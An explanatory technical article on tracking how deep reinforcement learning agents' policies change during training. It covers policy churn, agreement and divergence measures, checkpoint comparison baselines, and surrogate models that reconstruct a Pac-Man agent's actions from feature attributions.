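# Tracking how a deep reinforcement learning agent's behaviour changes during training

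## What it means for an agent's behaviour to change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot body. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and the next observation. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network with many layers, and training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, so that the agent collects more reward.

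An agent's policy is the rule that gives an action for each observation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always give the same action for the same observation, from stochastic policies, which assign a probability to every action and sample one accordingly. The tutorial also separates the state, a complete description of the environment, from the observation, which may leave some of it out. Most papers write "state" for both, although the network receives only the observation.

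Agents come in two main families. A value-based agent estimates how much reward it would collect after taking each available action. This estimate is the action's Q value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q value, called the greedy action. During training, it usually also takes occasional random actions to try things it would otherwise miss. A policy-gradient agent's network outputs the action probabilities directly, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected reward.

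How an agent turns value estimates into actions affects how abruptly its behaviour can change. A table in Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), illustrates this with two actions whose estimated values change slightly, from 4.90 and 5.10 to 5.05 and 4.95. If the agent picks at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate, its probability of taking the first action jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. If it instead uses probabilities that vary smoothly with the estimates, that probability rises only from 0.45 to 0.53.

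An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting situation to an end. The return is the reward the agent collects over it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, an agent that arrives after 15 steps earns about 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps earns about 0.84. Task success is a coarser measure, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, and it would score these two agents the same. Researchers also save copies of the network at intervals during training. Each copy is a checkpoint. Anyone can load it later and test it on any observation they like, which is how one compares the agent of today with the agent of last week.

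### Why the return curve is not enough

Researchers usually plot a training run as a curve of return against training time. The curve shows how well the agent performs, but many different sequences of actions can produce the same return. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, illustrate this with a small grid world in which two optimal policies behave differently.

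The same thing happens in trained agents. In *ReLVis*, Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019) built a tool for looking through the episodes of a training run because they considered reward "not a robust indicator" of the strategy an agent has learned. One of their test tasks was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Some agents succeeded with a single swing, while others needed a double swing, which appeared earlier in training. On a harder task, a two-legged walker found a working gait and later lost it.

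Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents ten times on each of 18 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed. The agents earned high returns, but their policies differed greatly. From the same starting position, one version of a running "cheetah" moved off with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium hop that turned into a larger jump. A high return therefore does not determine the gait. These were separate training runs and not checkpoints of one run, so they do not show that a single agent moves between such gaits during training.

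Task success can hide just as much if the criterion is loose. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight published control policies could keep humanoid robots standing on one leg. Most did not simply fall over, and the strongest stayed upright by hopping or putting the other foot back down. Under a criterion that ruled out both, none of the eight held a single clean stance in 90 test motions.

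A policy can keep changing while the performance curve is flat. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that the greedy action of value-based agents playing Atari games still changed in about 5% of states at every learning update late in training, when performance had levelled off. Kanervisto and colleagues compared checkpoints by the states they visit and found that behaviour changes most early in learning and less as the return rises. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but both findings could hold for a single agent, since it can switch actions in states where the choice hardly affects where it ends up.

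### Four measures

Action agreement is the simplest measure. Take N observations, ask both policies for their preferred action on each, and count the matches:

agreement = (number of observations with the same action) / N

In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) score a surrogate model, a simpler model that predicts what the agent will do, by the expected share of states on which its predicted action equals the network's highest-valued one. The same measure can be used to compare two checkpoints.

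Agreement ignores how strongly a policy prefers its top action. Total variation distance takes that into account. For policies π and π′ in state s it is half the summed difference of their action probabilities:

TV = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

The total variation distance between two policies in a given state is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Schaul and colleagues average it over states. For two deterministic policies, the distance is 1 in states where they choose different actions and 0 elsewhere, so the average is one minus the fraction of states where they agree.

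Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log-ratio, weighted by how often the first policy takes each action:

KL(π‖π′) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π′(a|s)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical and has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if π sometimes takes an action to which π′ gives zero probability, so it is poorly suited to deterministic policies. Swapping π and π′ generally changes the result, so Hussing and colleagues use a symmetric version.

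Policy entropy describes one policy and compares nothing:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The policy's entropy in a state is zero when the policy always picks the same action there and highest when all actions are equally likely (about 1.10 for three actions, using natural logarithms).

These measures can pull apart, as two invented changes in a three-action policy show.

| Probabilities before → after | Same top action? | TV | KL (before‖after) | Entropy before → after |
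|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) → (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | no | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) → (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | yes | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 → 1.09 |

In the upper row, a slight shift flips the preferred action, so agreement on that observation drops to zero while the other measures barely register the change. In the lower row, a confident policy becomes nearly random, which agreement does not detect. A study of a stochastic agent should therefore report at least one measure of each kind. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, exact matches almost never occur, so researchers measure the distance between the two actions instead.

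### Which states, and which reference

All these comparisons are averages over states, which have to be chosen. One option is to collect a fixed set of observations and test every checkpoint on it, so that any change in the result comes from the policy. However, the set may contain situations the agent never encounters. Kanervisto and colleagues give an example of two policies on a grid that differ only in cells they cannot reach. The policies behave identically in practice, but a comparison of their actions over the whole grid still shows a large difference.

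They raise two further problems for any measure based only on actions. At a "doorway", one different action decides whether the agent ever reaches the other half of the world, yet it counts no more than a difference anywhere else. And in a very random environment, two policies with quite different preferences may move around in the same way. They therefore compare the states that policies visit rather than the actions they take. This requires running new episodes from every checkpoint, and more of them in noisier environments. It also doesn't show what the network does with a given input, which still requires comparing actions.

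The other option is to compare actions on the states the current agent visits. These are the states that matter for its performance, but they change as the agent learns, so a rise in agreement may mean only that the agent now visits easier states. Hussing and colleagues pool the states visited by each policy they compare, and note that this may mean measuring two algorithms on different states. I would not call any of these choices correct in general, but an agreement figure is close to meaningless if the states used to measure it aren't reported.

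The meaning of a measured change also depends on the reference used for comparison. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one measures how fast behaviour is changing, but the result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Comparing each checkpoint with the final one measures how much behaviour still has to change, but this can be calculated only after training ends. A fixed strategy written by hand, such as "always turn left", provides a reference with the same meaning throughout training, provided it is relevant to the agent's behaviour.

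### A worked example

An agent might be trained in a maze with three junctions. At each junction, the path splits into left and right branches of equal length that later rejoin. The agent can go forward, left or right, and its only reward is at the exit. The test set has ten observations, seven from the corridors that every route shares and one from each junction. Checkpoints A, B and C, saved in that order, are deterministic and all reach the exit in the same number of steps, so their returns are equal.

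| Checkpoint | Seven corridor observations | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward | left | left | right |
| B | forward | right | right | left |
| C | forward | left | right | left |

Checkpoints A and B match only on the seven corridor observations, which is 70% agreement. A and C also match at junction 1, which brings agreement to 80%. B and C match in the corridors and at junctions 2 and 3, which is 90%. The average total variation distances are therefore 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Policy entropy is zero for all three checkpoints, even though each uses three different actions in the maze, because entropy measures the spread of choices within one state.

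How much an agent's behaviour appears to change depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the previous checkpoint, the agent changed its action on three of ten observations between A and B and on one of ten between B and C, for a total of four changes. Yet A and C differ on only two observations, because the choice at junction 1 flipped and then flipped back. A and C each match the fixed strategy "forward in corridors, left at junctions" on 90% of observations, and B matches it on 80%, even though A and C turn opposite ways at two of the three junctions.

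Now take a guesser that ignores the observation and always answers "forward", the commonest action. It matches each checkpoint on seven observations out of ten. So the 70% agreement between A and B, which sounds like a fair resemblance, is exactly what one gets by knowing nothing about the junctions. A simple correction asks how much of the room above the baseline a comparison fills:

corrected agreement = (agreement − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

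| Pair | Raw agreement | Always "forward" | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| A and C | 80% | 70% | 0.33 |
| B and C | 90% | 70% | 0.67 |

Here the corrected figures equal the share of junctions at which the two checkpoints turn the same way (none, one and two out of three). Junctions are the only places where the agent has a real choice. The raw figures depend heavily on the mix of observations in the test set. Adding ten more corridor observations raises the agreement between A and B to 85%, although neither policy has changed. The baseline also rises to 85%, so the corrected figure stays at zero.

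Other baselines can give different results. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, uses the same correction, but its baseline is the agreement expected if each policy kept its overall mix of actions but ignored the observation. For A and B that is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.53, which gives a kappa of 0.36 even though the two policies disagree at every junction. The most-common-action baseline is never lower than kappa's, and it is the natural choice for a surrogate model, because a model that cannot beat a constant guess explains nothing about how the agent responds to its observations.

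Chen and colleagues' definition of agreement does not correct for how often the agent takes its most common action. This omission matters most when one follows an agent through training, because that frequency changes. Suppose an early checkpoint presses the same button on 95% of observations, while a later checkpoint's most common action covers only 40%. If a surrogate model's agreement falls from 96% on the first to 80% on the second, its corrected score still rises from 0.20 to 0.67, so the model captures far more of what the later agent does.

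## Comparing each version of the agent with the one before

The most direct way to follow an agent's behaviour is to save a copy, train the agent a little longer, and compare it with the copy. The shortest interval is one learning update, which adjusts the network's weights using a batch of past experience. Schaul and colleagues measured how much a value-based agent's greedy policy changes over one update, and found far more change than most specialists expected. They called this rapid change in the agent's preferred actions "policy churn". Much of it does not improve the agent's return.

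The measurement takes little extra computation because many value-based agents already keep an older copy of their own network. This copy, the target network, stays fixed between refreshes and supplies the value estimates that the online network, which changes at every update, is trained to match. In DoubleDQN, a standard agent for Atari games, the training program refreshes the copy every 7,500 updates, so one update after each refresh the two networks are exactly one update apart. At those moments, the researchers gave both networks the same observations from the replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience, and counted how often their highest-valued actions differed.

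Write W(k) for the fraction of states in which the preferred action changes between update k and update k + 1. If performance levels off after P updates, the cumulative change up to that point is

W(0) + W(1) + … + W(P − 1)

and the average of W(k) after P shows how much the policy keeps changing on the plateau. A cumulative change of 3 means that the preferred action changed three times in the average state, including changes that later reversed.

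### How fast preferred actions change

Schaul and colleagues ran two agents on 15 Atari games, with three random seeds per game. DoubleDQN changed its greedy action in about 9% of states per update, and R2D2 in about 6%. Unlike DoubleDQN, R2D2 has a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. It also uses a different learning rule and batches 80 times as large. Since the two rates are similar, none of these design choices seems to be essential for such frequent changes. On six levels of a 3D environment, R2D2 changed its greedy action in about 20% of states per update.

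The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000 and individual answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, but the measured number is about one.

Over a whole run, these changes add up to very large totals. DoubleDQN makes roughly ten million updates, so its preferred action changes about a million times in the average state. R2D2 made only 40,000 updates in these experiments, which at 6% per update comes to about 2,400 changes. The total depends heavily on how many steps an algorithm splits its learning into, so it can't be used to rank agents that learn in steps of different sizes. Still, both totals are far larger than those of exact methods such as value iteration, which computes the value of every state from a complete model of the environment and solved a small grid world with a cumulative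 change of 0.57.

Churn persists after performance levels off, even in the game Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal. Low churn does not mean that learning has succeeded. In the game Freeway, two of the three DoubleDQN runs collapsed to a score of zero, and they had much lower churn than the run that reached a high score.

### Which causes survive testing

Schaul and colleagues looked at which actions replaced which and found no sign that the switches were mainly between actions with the same effect. In Pong, for example, only up, down and staying still matter, so a switch between two buttons that both move the paddle up would not change how the agent plays. The researchers also gave R2D2 three copies of every action, for a total of 54, and the switches still were not concentrated among the copies.

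Small action gaps cause some of the churn. The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q values in a state. When it is tiny, a slight error in either value reverses their order. The researchers tested this with Advantage Learning, an algorithm that widens the gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions. Churn fell substantially but did not disappear.

Another possible cause was the changing stream of experience, since a new policy visits new states and so produces new training data. To remove this loop, the researchers trained DoubleDQN for 50 million frames, then had a frozen copy do all the playing while a second copy kept learning from the resulting data. The learning copy churned as before. They also replaced its learning targets, which normally rely on the network's own estimates, with the returns the frozen agent actually collected (Monte Carlo returns).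 The learning copy still churned, so moving targets are not necessary for churn.

Freezing every layer except the last, so that the Q values became weighted sums of fixed features, greatly reduced churn. Letting more layers learn raised it again, with the biggest increase between one trainable layer and two.

The paper concludes that churn occurs only when two conditions hold together. First, the network must share its weights across all states, as deep networks do, so that an update computed from 32 stored transitions can change the values of any state. Second, the updates must be noisy, for example because batches are small or the learning rate is high. The evidence for the first condition is more direct. The clearest test of the second comes from Catch, a toy game with a falling ball and a paddle, where gradually cutting the learning rate tenfold reduced the churn that remained after the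 agent had mastered the game.

### Churn as a source of exploration

An agent that always takes its greedy action in a nearly deterministic game should see very little of the game. DoubleDQN takes 1% of its actions at random to prevent this. Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions after the first 2% of training, and performance held up in many games. They then restored the random actions but let the target network choose the other moves, so that the acting policy changed only once every 7,500 updates. Performance fell in some games. When they removed the random actions and also let the target network choose the moves, performance collapsed in most games.

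A greedy policy that keeps changing therefore provides some of the exploration that researchers had credited to random actions. The paper suggests it might even explore better than random actions do. The next greedy action often undoes a single random move, whereas a slightly different network can behave differently for several steps in a row and tends to choose among actions that already look good.

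The agent needs only a small part of its churn for exploration. It kept most of the benefit when a separate network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, chose its actions. The effect also depends on the agent. Without random actions, R2D2 explored worse in about half the games, despite its high churn.

### How value churn and policy churn feed each other

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, extend the analysis to agents with a separate policy network. They define churn as the change in a network's outputs on inputs outside the batch it has just learned from:

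churn = average over reference inputs x of d(f_new(x), f_old(x))

Here d is any measure of distance between outputs. Value churn is this change in the Q values, and policy churn is this change in the actions or their probabilities.

To a first approximation, the value churn in a state outside the batch is the product of the step size, the error being corrected, and the overlap between that state's gradient and the gradient of the state being updated. The overlap is the degree to which the same weights influence both states' values, and it is why a correction in one part of a game can alter the agent's preferences in another.

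In an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic), the two kinds of churn form a cycle. An update to the critic shifts values in states outside its batch. The actor then trains on those shifted values, and its update changes actions in other states. Those actions help determine the targets for the critic's next update, which is biased as a result. Tang and Berseth derive the bias terms for two successive updates and argue that they can accumulate and amplify each other. They leave a proof of the long-run effect to future work, and in two of their actor-critic agents, TD3 and SAC, the measured churn levelled off after enough updates.

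The measurements compare the current network with copies from up to 20 updates earlier in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and up to 50 updates earlier in simulated robot control. In MinAtar, DoubleDQN's preferred action came to differ from an earlier copy's in more than 20% of states.

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch at each update and adds a penalty for changing the outputs on it:

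total loss = usual loss + λ × (change in outputs on the second batch)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. CHAIN reduced churn in every type of agent they tested and usually improved the return. Some of the largest gains came with big networks. For PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the action probabilities, they made the networks four times wider and trained a simulated four-legged "ant". The final return averaged 3,014 without CHAIN and 4,917 with it, over six seeds. On six maze datasets for agents that learn only from recorded experience, the results were mixed: penalising policy churn raised the score on five and lowered it on the sixth.

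These gains are compatible with the finding that churn helps exploration, because CHAIN lowers churn without eliminating it and its DoubleDQN agents still took random actions. Advantage Learning also reduced churn, and it trained successfully even without random actions. It is less clear whether CHAIN works by reducing churn specifically or just by making learning more cautious. Tang and Berseth tried lowering the learning rate instead and concluded that this is no substitute. Their figures support this for TD3, whose return on a walking task fell from 4,059 to 2,775 when they halved the learning rate. But DoubleDQN improved with a lower learning rate in both games they tried, from 15.1 to 19.3 in Asterix and from 49.2 to 55.8 in Freeway.

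They also connect churn to continual learning, in which one network must keep learning as its tasks change. Such networks can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. One warning sign is that the gradients for different inputs become too alike, and reducing churn makes them less alike. The link is theoretical, since their experiments trained each agent on a single task.

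### Churn in policy-gradient agents

Agents that output probabilities might churn less, since smoothly varying probabilities barely change when two value estimates swap order. A theorem by Hussing and colleagues bounds the change for policies whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is a temperature. If no Q value differs by more than κα between two networks, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ.

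The most likely action can still change often. In a preliminary experiment with IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, Schaul and colleagues found churn comparable to that of their other Atari agents. IMPALA's churn fell to zero over training because the learning rate did. Churn faded for the same reason in Tang and Berseth's PPO runs. A drop in churn late in training may therefore reflect only the learning-rate schedule.

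Churn can also occur under PPO, because PPO limits each update only on states in the current batch. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes an example in a small navigation task with several rooms. The best route ran through the bottom of the map, but PPO learned to avoid the bottom room and settled on a worse route through the top. The paper attributes this to value churn, in which the value network generalised wrongly from one area to another. A modified version, which evaluated each policy for longer and made only 40 policy changes in 195 rounds of training, found the best route. This is an interpretation of a single experiment, but it suggests that churn can push an agent from one strategy to another, as well as adding harmless noise around a fixed one.

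### When a change exceeds the normal churn

Anyone comparing checkpoints needs to know how much disagreement churn alone would produce over the same number of updates. If each update switched a random 6% of states to another of R2D2's 18 actions, the agent's action would differ in about 70% of states after 20 updates and about 94% after 100. Multiplying the rate for one update by the number of updates doesn't work, because it would give an impossible 120% after 20 updates.

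Schaul and colleagues found that the share of states in which R2D2's preferred action differs from an earlier version's rises quickly and then levels off, in most games between 20% and 60%. The share is only slightly higher after 100 updates than after 20. They explain that churn affects only a subset of states, and that in those states the preferred action can switch back as easily as away. For DoubleDQN, the pattern varies by game. In Gravitar, the share keeps growing with the number of updates between versions, while in Skiing it is almost as high after one update as after 100.

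This plateau is the noise floor for comparing checkpoints, and researchers have to measure it for each agent and task. They can take a stretch of training in which the strategy is known to be steady, use fixed test states to compare many pairs of checkpoints the same number of updates apart, and record the typical and highest disagreement. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern of R2D2.

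| Updates between checkpoints | Normal disagreement: typical | Normal disagreement: highest | Measured disagreement | Excess over the highest normal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 9% | 20% | 11 points |
| 100 | 30% | 35% | 20% | none |
| 100 | 30% | 35% | 33% | none |
| 100 | 30% | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

A disagreement of 20% is remarkable after one update but not after 100. Of the three comparisons over 100 updates, only the last gives reason to suspect a new strategy. The floor also has to come from the same period of training as the comparison, because churn is usually higher early on and falls as the learning rate does.

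A steady stretch is hard to find, since a flat return does not guarantee one. A check that takes more compute avoids this problem. The researcher copies a checkpoint, trains the two copies separately for 100 updates on different random batches, and compares all three networks. If each copy differs from the parent on 30% of states and the copies differ from each other on 30%, churn explains all of the change. If each copy differs from the parent on 50% but the copies differ from each other on only 30%, both have moved in the same direction.

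Runs from different random seeds provide another reference by showing how far apart two equally good agents can end up after training. That distance depends on the algorithm. Hussing and colleagues raised the temperature wherever an agent's two value networks disagreed, which reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100.

An overall percentage can also hide a real change of strategy. In Catch, once the agent had mastered the game, most churn occurred while the ball was still high and the exact move hardly mattered. In critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the return, the preferred action changed less and less often. If 100 of 1,000 test states are critical, and normal disagreement is 3% in those and 33% in the rest, the overall figure is 30%. A new strategy that raises disagreement in the critical states to 40% raises the overall figure only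 to 33.7%, which is within the normal range in the table. Reporting the two groups separately makes such a change obvious. The action gap can be used to tell them apart, although early in training the agent's own Q values may be a poor guide to which states are critical.

### Which disagreements matter

Even when disagreement exceeds the floor, a percentage does not describe the new behaviour. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds states where two agents choose different actions and shows what follows from each choice. One agent, the Leader, plays the game, and at every step the program checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. When the two differ, the Disagreer plays on alone for a few steps (five in the paper's version of the game Frogger), and the program records where it ends up. The program then restores the earlier state, and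 the Leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game the comparison covers.

This produces far too many disagreements to watch, so the algorithm ranks them by outcome:

importance = |V(state the Leader reaches) − V(state the Disagreer reaches)|

V is the sum of both agents' value estimates, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the agents rate one end state 0.9 and 0.8 and the other 0.3 and 0.4, the importance is |1.7 − 0.7| = 1.0. If one agent overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the importance is zero. Ranking differences between checkpoints this way would put most switches between equally good actions at the bottom of the list. The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. It also requires reasonably accurate value estimates, which an early checkpoint may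 lack.

Amitai and Amir tested the resulting video summaries on people, comparing them with summaries from an older method that picks important moments for each agent separately. In the first study, 74 participants judged which of two Frogger agents was better. They did significantly better with the disagreement summaries on all three pairs of agents, including one pair with the same rewards that had trained for 2,000 and 1,000 episodes. In the second study, 45 participants compared driving agents with different priorities, such as speed or distance from other cars. This task is closer to recognising a change of strategy, but the evidence from it is weaker. The disagreement summaries had a significant advantage in one comparison, largely because the older method happened to select misleading clips of one agent.

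A later checkpoint may disagree with an earlier one because it is more skilled or because it does the task in another way. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. They count a disagreement as one of preference if both agents are confident in their chosen actions, place a similar value on the state where they disagree, and give similar ratings to the states they each reach a few steps later. If one agent rates its outcome much lower than the other does, the disagreement more likely reflects a difference in ability. Their test case is a car that must merge into a lane, either safely behind another vehicle or quickly in front of it.

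The suggested thresholds are a confidence of at least 0.8 and value differences of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence score comes from a softmax, which turns Q values into numbers that add up to 1, so the score depends on the size of the rewards. If there are two actions and their Q values differ by 1, the score is 0.73, and multiplying all rewards by ten raises it to almost 1. The confidence threshold therefore needs adjusting for each task.

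A complete description of a new policy is sometimes clearer than a description of only what has changed. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), participants memorised a simple policy for moving through a maze, then used a decision tree to predict another agent's actions. Some trees gave the agent's action in every case, and others gave it only where it differed from the memorised policy. The complete trees generally worked better when they were the same size as the difference-only trees or smaller, and were no worse when they were larger.

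## Predicting actions from the features that drive the network

Counting the observations on which two checkpoints choose different actions shows how much an agent has changed, but not which parts of the observation its network responds to. A surrogate model that predicts the agent's actions can help identify those parts, provided a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. If a surrogate that uses only the positions of the ghosts predicts most of a Pac-Man agent's moves, the agent's choices probably depend on the ghosts. Building a surrogate for every checkpoint can show when the agent began responding to something new.

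Researchers usually train the surrogate, the model that approximates the agent's decisions. They may fit a smaller network or a set of readable rules to those decisions, using only logs of play. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, for example, reports that a learned surrogate closely approximates a target agent's decisions on a suite of Atari games. Chen and colleagues' action reconstruction method needs no such training. It measures how each part of the observation affects the network's outputs and combines the results into a predicted action.

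### From feature scores to a predicted action

The method starts from an attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributes to one of the network's outputs. In Pac-Man, a feature can be a piece of food or a ghost at a particular place in the maze. There are two common ways to compute the scores. Gradient methods work out how much the output would change if the feature's value changed very slightly. Perturbation methods alter the feature outright and run the network again. The simplest of these, occlusion (OC-1 in the paper), removes one feature at a time:

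score of feature i for action a = output for a with feature i present − output for a with feature i removed

An ordinary attribution map shows one number per feature, for one action. Chen and colleagues compute the scores for every action and label each feature with the action it supports most:

G(s)ᵢ = the action a with the highest score for feature i in state s

They call this a behaviour-level attribution. Food just north of Pac-Man should get the label "go north", and a ghost there should get "go south".

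The labels then have to be combined, but not every feature's label should count. Chen and colleagues altered all the features at a given distance from Pac-Man and checked whether the network's action changed, using 6,000 states from 20 rounds of the game. Altering distant features rarely changed the action. Attribution methods can still give distant features high scores, so a vote among all features could include a lot of noise.

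The researchers therefore define a reachability r for each feature, where a low number means the feature is close to affecting the agent. They choose the formula by hand for each game. In Pac-Man, r is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between the feature and the agent. In Space Invaders, it is the straight-line distance. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, it is one plus the number of bricks between the agent and the brick in question.

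The local version of action reconstruction counts only features within a cutoff λ:

predicted action = the action a with the most features for which G(s)ᵢ = a and rᵢ ≤ λ

The kernel version counts every feature's vote but gives each vote a weight that shrinks with distance, here exp(−rᵢ²). It predicts the action with the largest total weight. The agreement score then compares these predictions with the network's highest-ranked actions.

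### One Pac-Man state by hand

Suppose Pac-Man stands at a crossing with six pieces of food and two ghosts nearby. The invented scores below illustrate occlusion applied to action probabilities. Each row adds up to zero because any probability a feature adds to one action comes from the others.

| Feature | Steps away | North | South | East | West | Action supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
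| Food A, to the west | 1 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.08 | west |
| Food B, to the west | 2 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.04 | west |
| Food C, to the north | 1 | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | north |
| Foods D, E and F, to the east (each) | 4, 5, 6 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 | east |
| Ghost G, to the west | 3 | +0.20 | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.30 | north |
| Ghost H, to the south | 2 | +0.10 | −0.16 | +0.04 | +0.02 | north |

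The agent goes north in this state. With a cutoff of three steps, the food counts two to one in favour of west, so a reconstruction based on food alone gets the action wrong. Both ghosts count in favour of north, so a reconstruction based on ghosts alone gets it right. Repeating this over thousands of states gives one agreement score for food and another for ghosts. Comparing such scores can show what an agent responds to.

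The cutoff can change the prediction. With a cutoff of six steps, the food-only prediction becomes east, because three pieces of food lie to the east, more than in any other direction. The kernel version predicts west, because it gives west a weight of about 0.386 (0.368 for food A and 0.018 for food B) and north 0.368, while the distant food contributes almost nothing.

A vote also ignores the size of the scores. Ghost G changes the probability of going north by 0.20, ten times the effect of food D on going east, but each counts as one vote. If all eight features within six steps vote, north and east tie at three votes each, even though the scores strongly favour north.

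### How well the reconstructions predict

Chen and colleagues tested the method on deep Q-network (DQN) agents, the value-based type from which DoubleDQN descends. One Pac-Man agent received grids marking each object's location, while the others received screen images. One of the image-based agents had a built-in attention mechanism, which weights parts of the image and was designed to make the agent easier to explain. The scores come from 7,419 frames for the agent with location grids and 6,000 for each of the others. All the Pac-Man scores in this comparison use food alone.

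| Agent | Best local agreement | Cutoff λ | Attribution method | Best kernel agreement | Attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, location grids | 0.66 | 0.15 | occlusion | 0.68 | occlusion |
| Pac-Man, image | 0.37 | 0.27 | occlusion | 0.31 | occlusion |
| Pac-Man, image, with attention | 0.39 | 0.58 | occlusion | 0.30 | occlusion |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | 0.01 | saliency map (gradient) | 0.31 | SmoothGrad |
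| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.60 | occlusion | 0.33 | occlusion |

Here λ is a fraction of the greatest possible reachability value in the game. Occlusion did best in every game except Space Invaders. For the agent with built-in attention, the best published reconstruction from its attention weights had reached 0.31. The local version improved on that result, but the kernel version did not.

Occlusion also did better in individual states. The gradient methods sometimes labelled food with a move that could not have reached it, while occlusion and SARFA, another perturbation method, gave sensible labels. Chen and colleagues suggest one reason is that methods such as SmoothGrad average over many altered observations, many of which could never occur in the game. Removing a piece of food from a location grid, by contrast, usually leaves a board that could occur, because eating the food has the same effect.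 An earlier paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), had already used perturbation because gradient maps of game agents were generally poor.

Only the location-grid agent is predictable enough for this surrogate to be very useful for understanding its behaviour. Correcting for the agent's most common action would lower these scores, perhaps by a lot. If the location-grid agent moved in its most common direction on 30% of frames, its score would drop from 0.66 to 0.51. With the same baseline, the score for image-based Pac-Man would drop from 0.37 to 0.10. The scores are also somewhat inflated because they are the best results over several attribution methods and, for the local version, many cutoffs.

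Chen and colleagues interpret the best cutoff as "how far an agent sees into the future". They argue that in Space Invaders, for example, the agent needs to deal only with the closest enemies. But the best cutoff also depends on the surrogate. A large cutoff can predict actions best because extra votes average out errors in the labels, and a small one can do so because distant labels are wrong. The experiment that altered features at a given distance is better evidence of how far the agent sees, because it measures changes in the network's own action.

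### Four agents at different stages of training

To track learning, the researchers trained four DQN agents on Pac-Man with location grids for different lengths of time. In 100 test matches, the agents succeeded 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of the time. A fifth network with random weights served as a baseline. For each network, over a range of cutoffs, they used occlusion and the local version to compute agreement separately for four kinds of feature, including food, ghosts and scared ghosts, which Pac-Man can temporarily eat for extra reward.

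The agent that never won already had an agreement score on ghosts close to the better-trained agents' scores and above the random network's. Its score was higher for ghosts than for food. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent first learns to survive by avoiding ghosts, and only later learns to win by eating the food. Agreement on scared ghosts rose as the success rate went from 0% to 90%, which they interpret as the agent gradually learning to hunt them.

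This is a plausible order for learning the game, and a reward curve would not reveal it. The result also shows that part of an agent's behaviour can be predictable before the agent has any success at the task. But the evidence for the proposed order is weaker than the evidence that the agreement scores differ.

Agreement doesn't measure whether the agent moves toward ghosts or away from them. A ghost's label is whichever action its presence makes more likely, and agreement is high if the agent takes that action. An agent that ran straight at ghosts could therefore score as well as one that fled from them. Supporting "survive first" would require counting how often the labels point away from the ghost, or simply checking whether the agent with no wins survives longer than an untrained one.

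An agent's growing confidence can also raise agreement without any change in strategy. The comparison of methods used softmax probabilities, which Chen and colleagues found gave better agreement than the raw values. If the chosen action has a probability of 0.98, removing a feature can raise that probability by at most 0.02 but can lower it by much more, so almost any feature with a noticeable effect will support the chosen action. Agreement may therefore rise for every kind of feature as training widens the gaps between an agent's values. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because agreement on ghosts was high from the start while agreement on scared ghosts rose, but it could explain part of the rise and part of the trained agents' lead over the random network.

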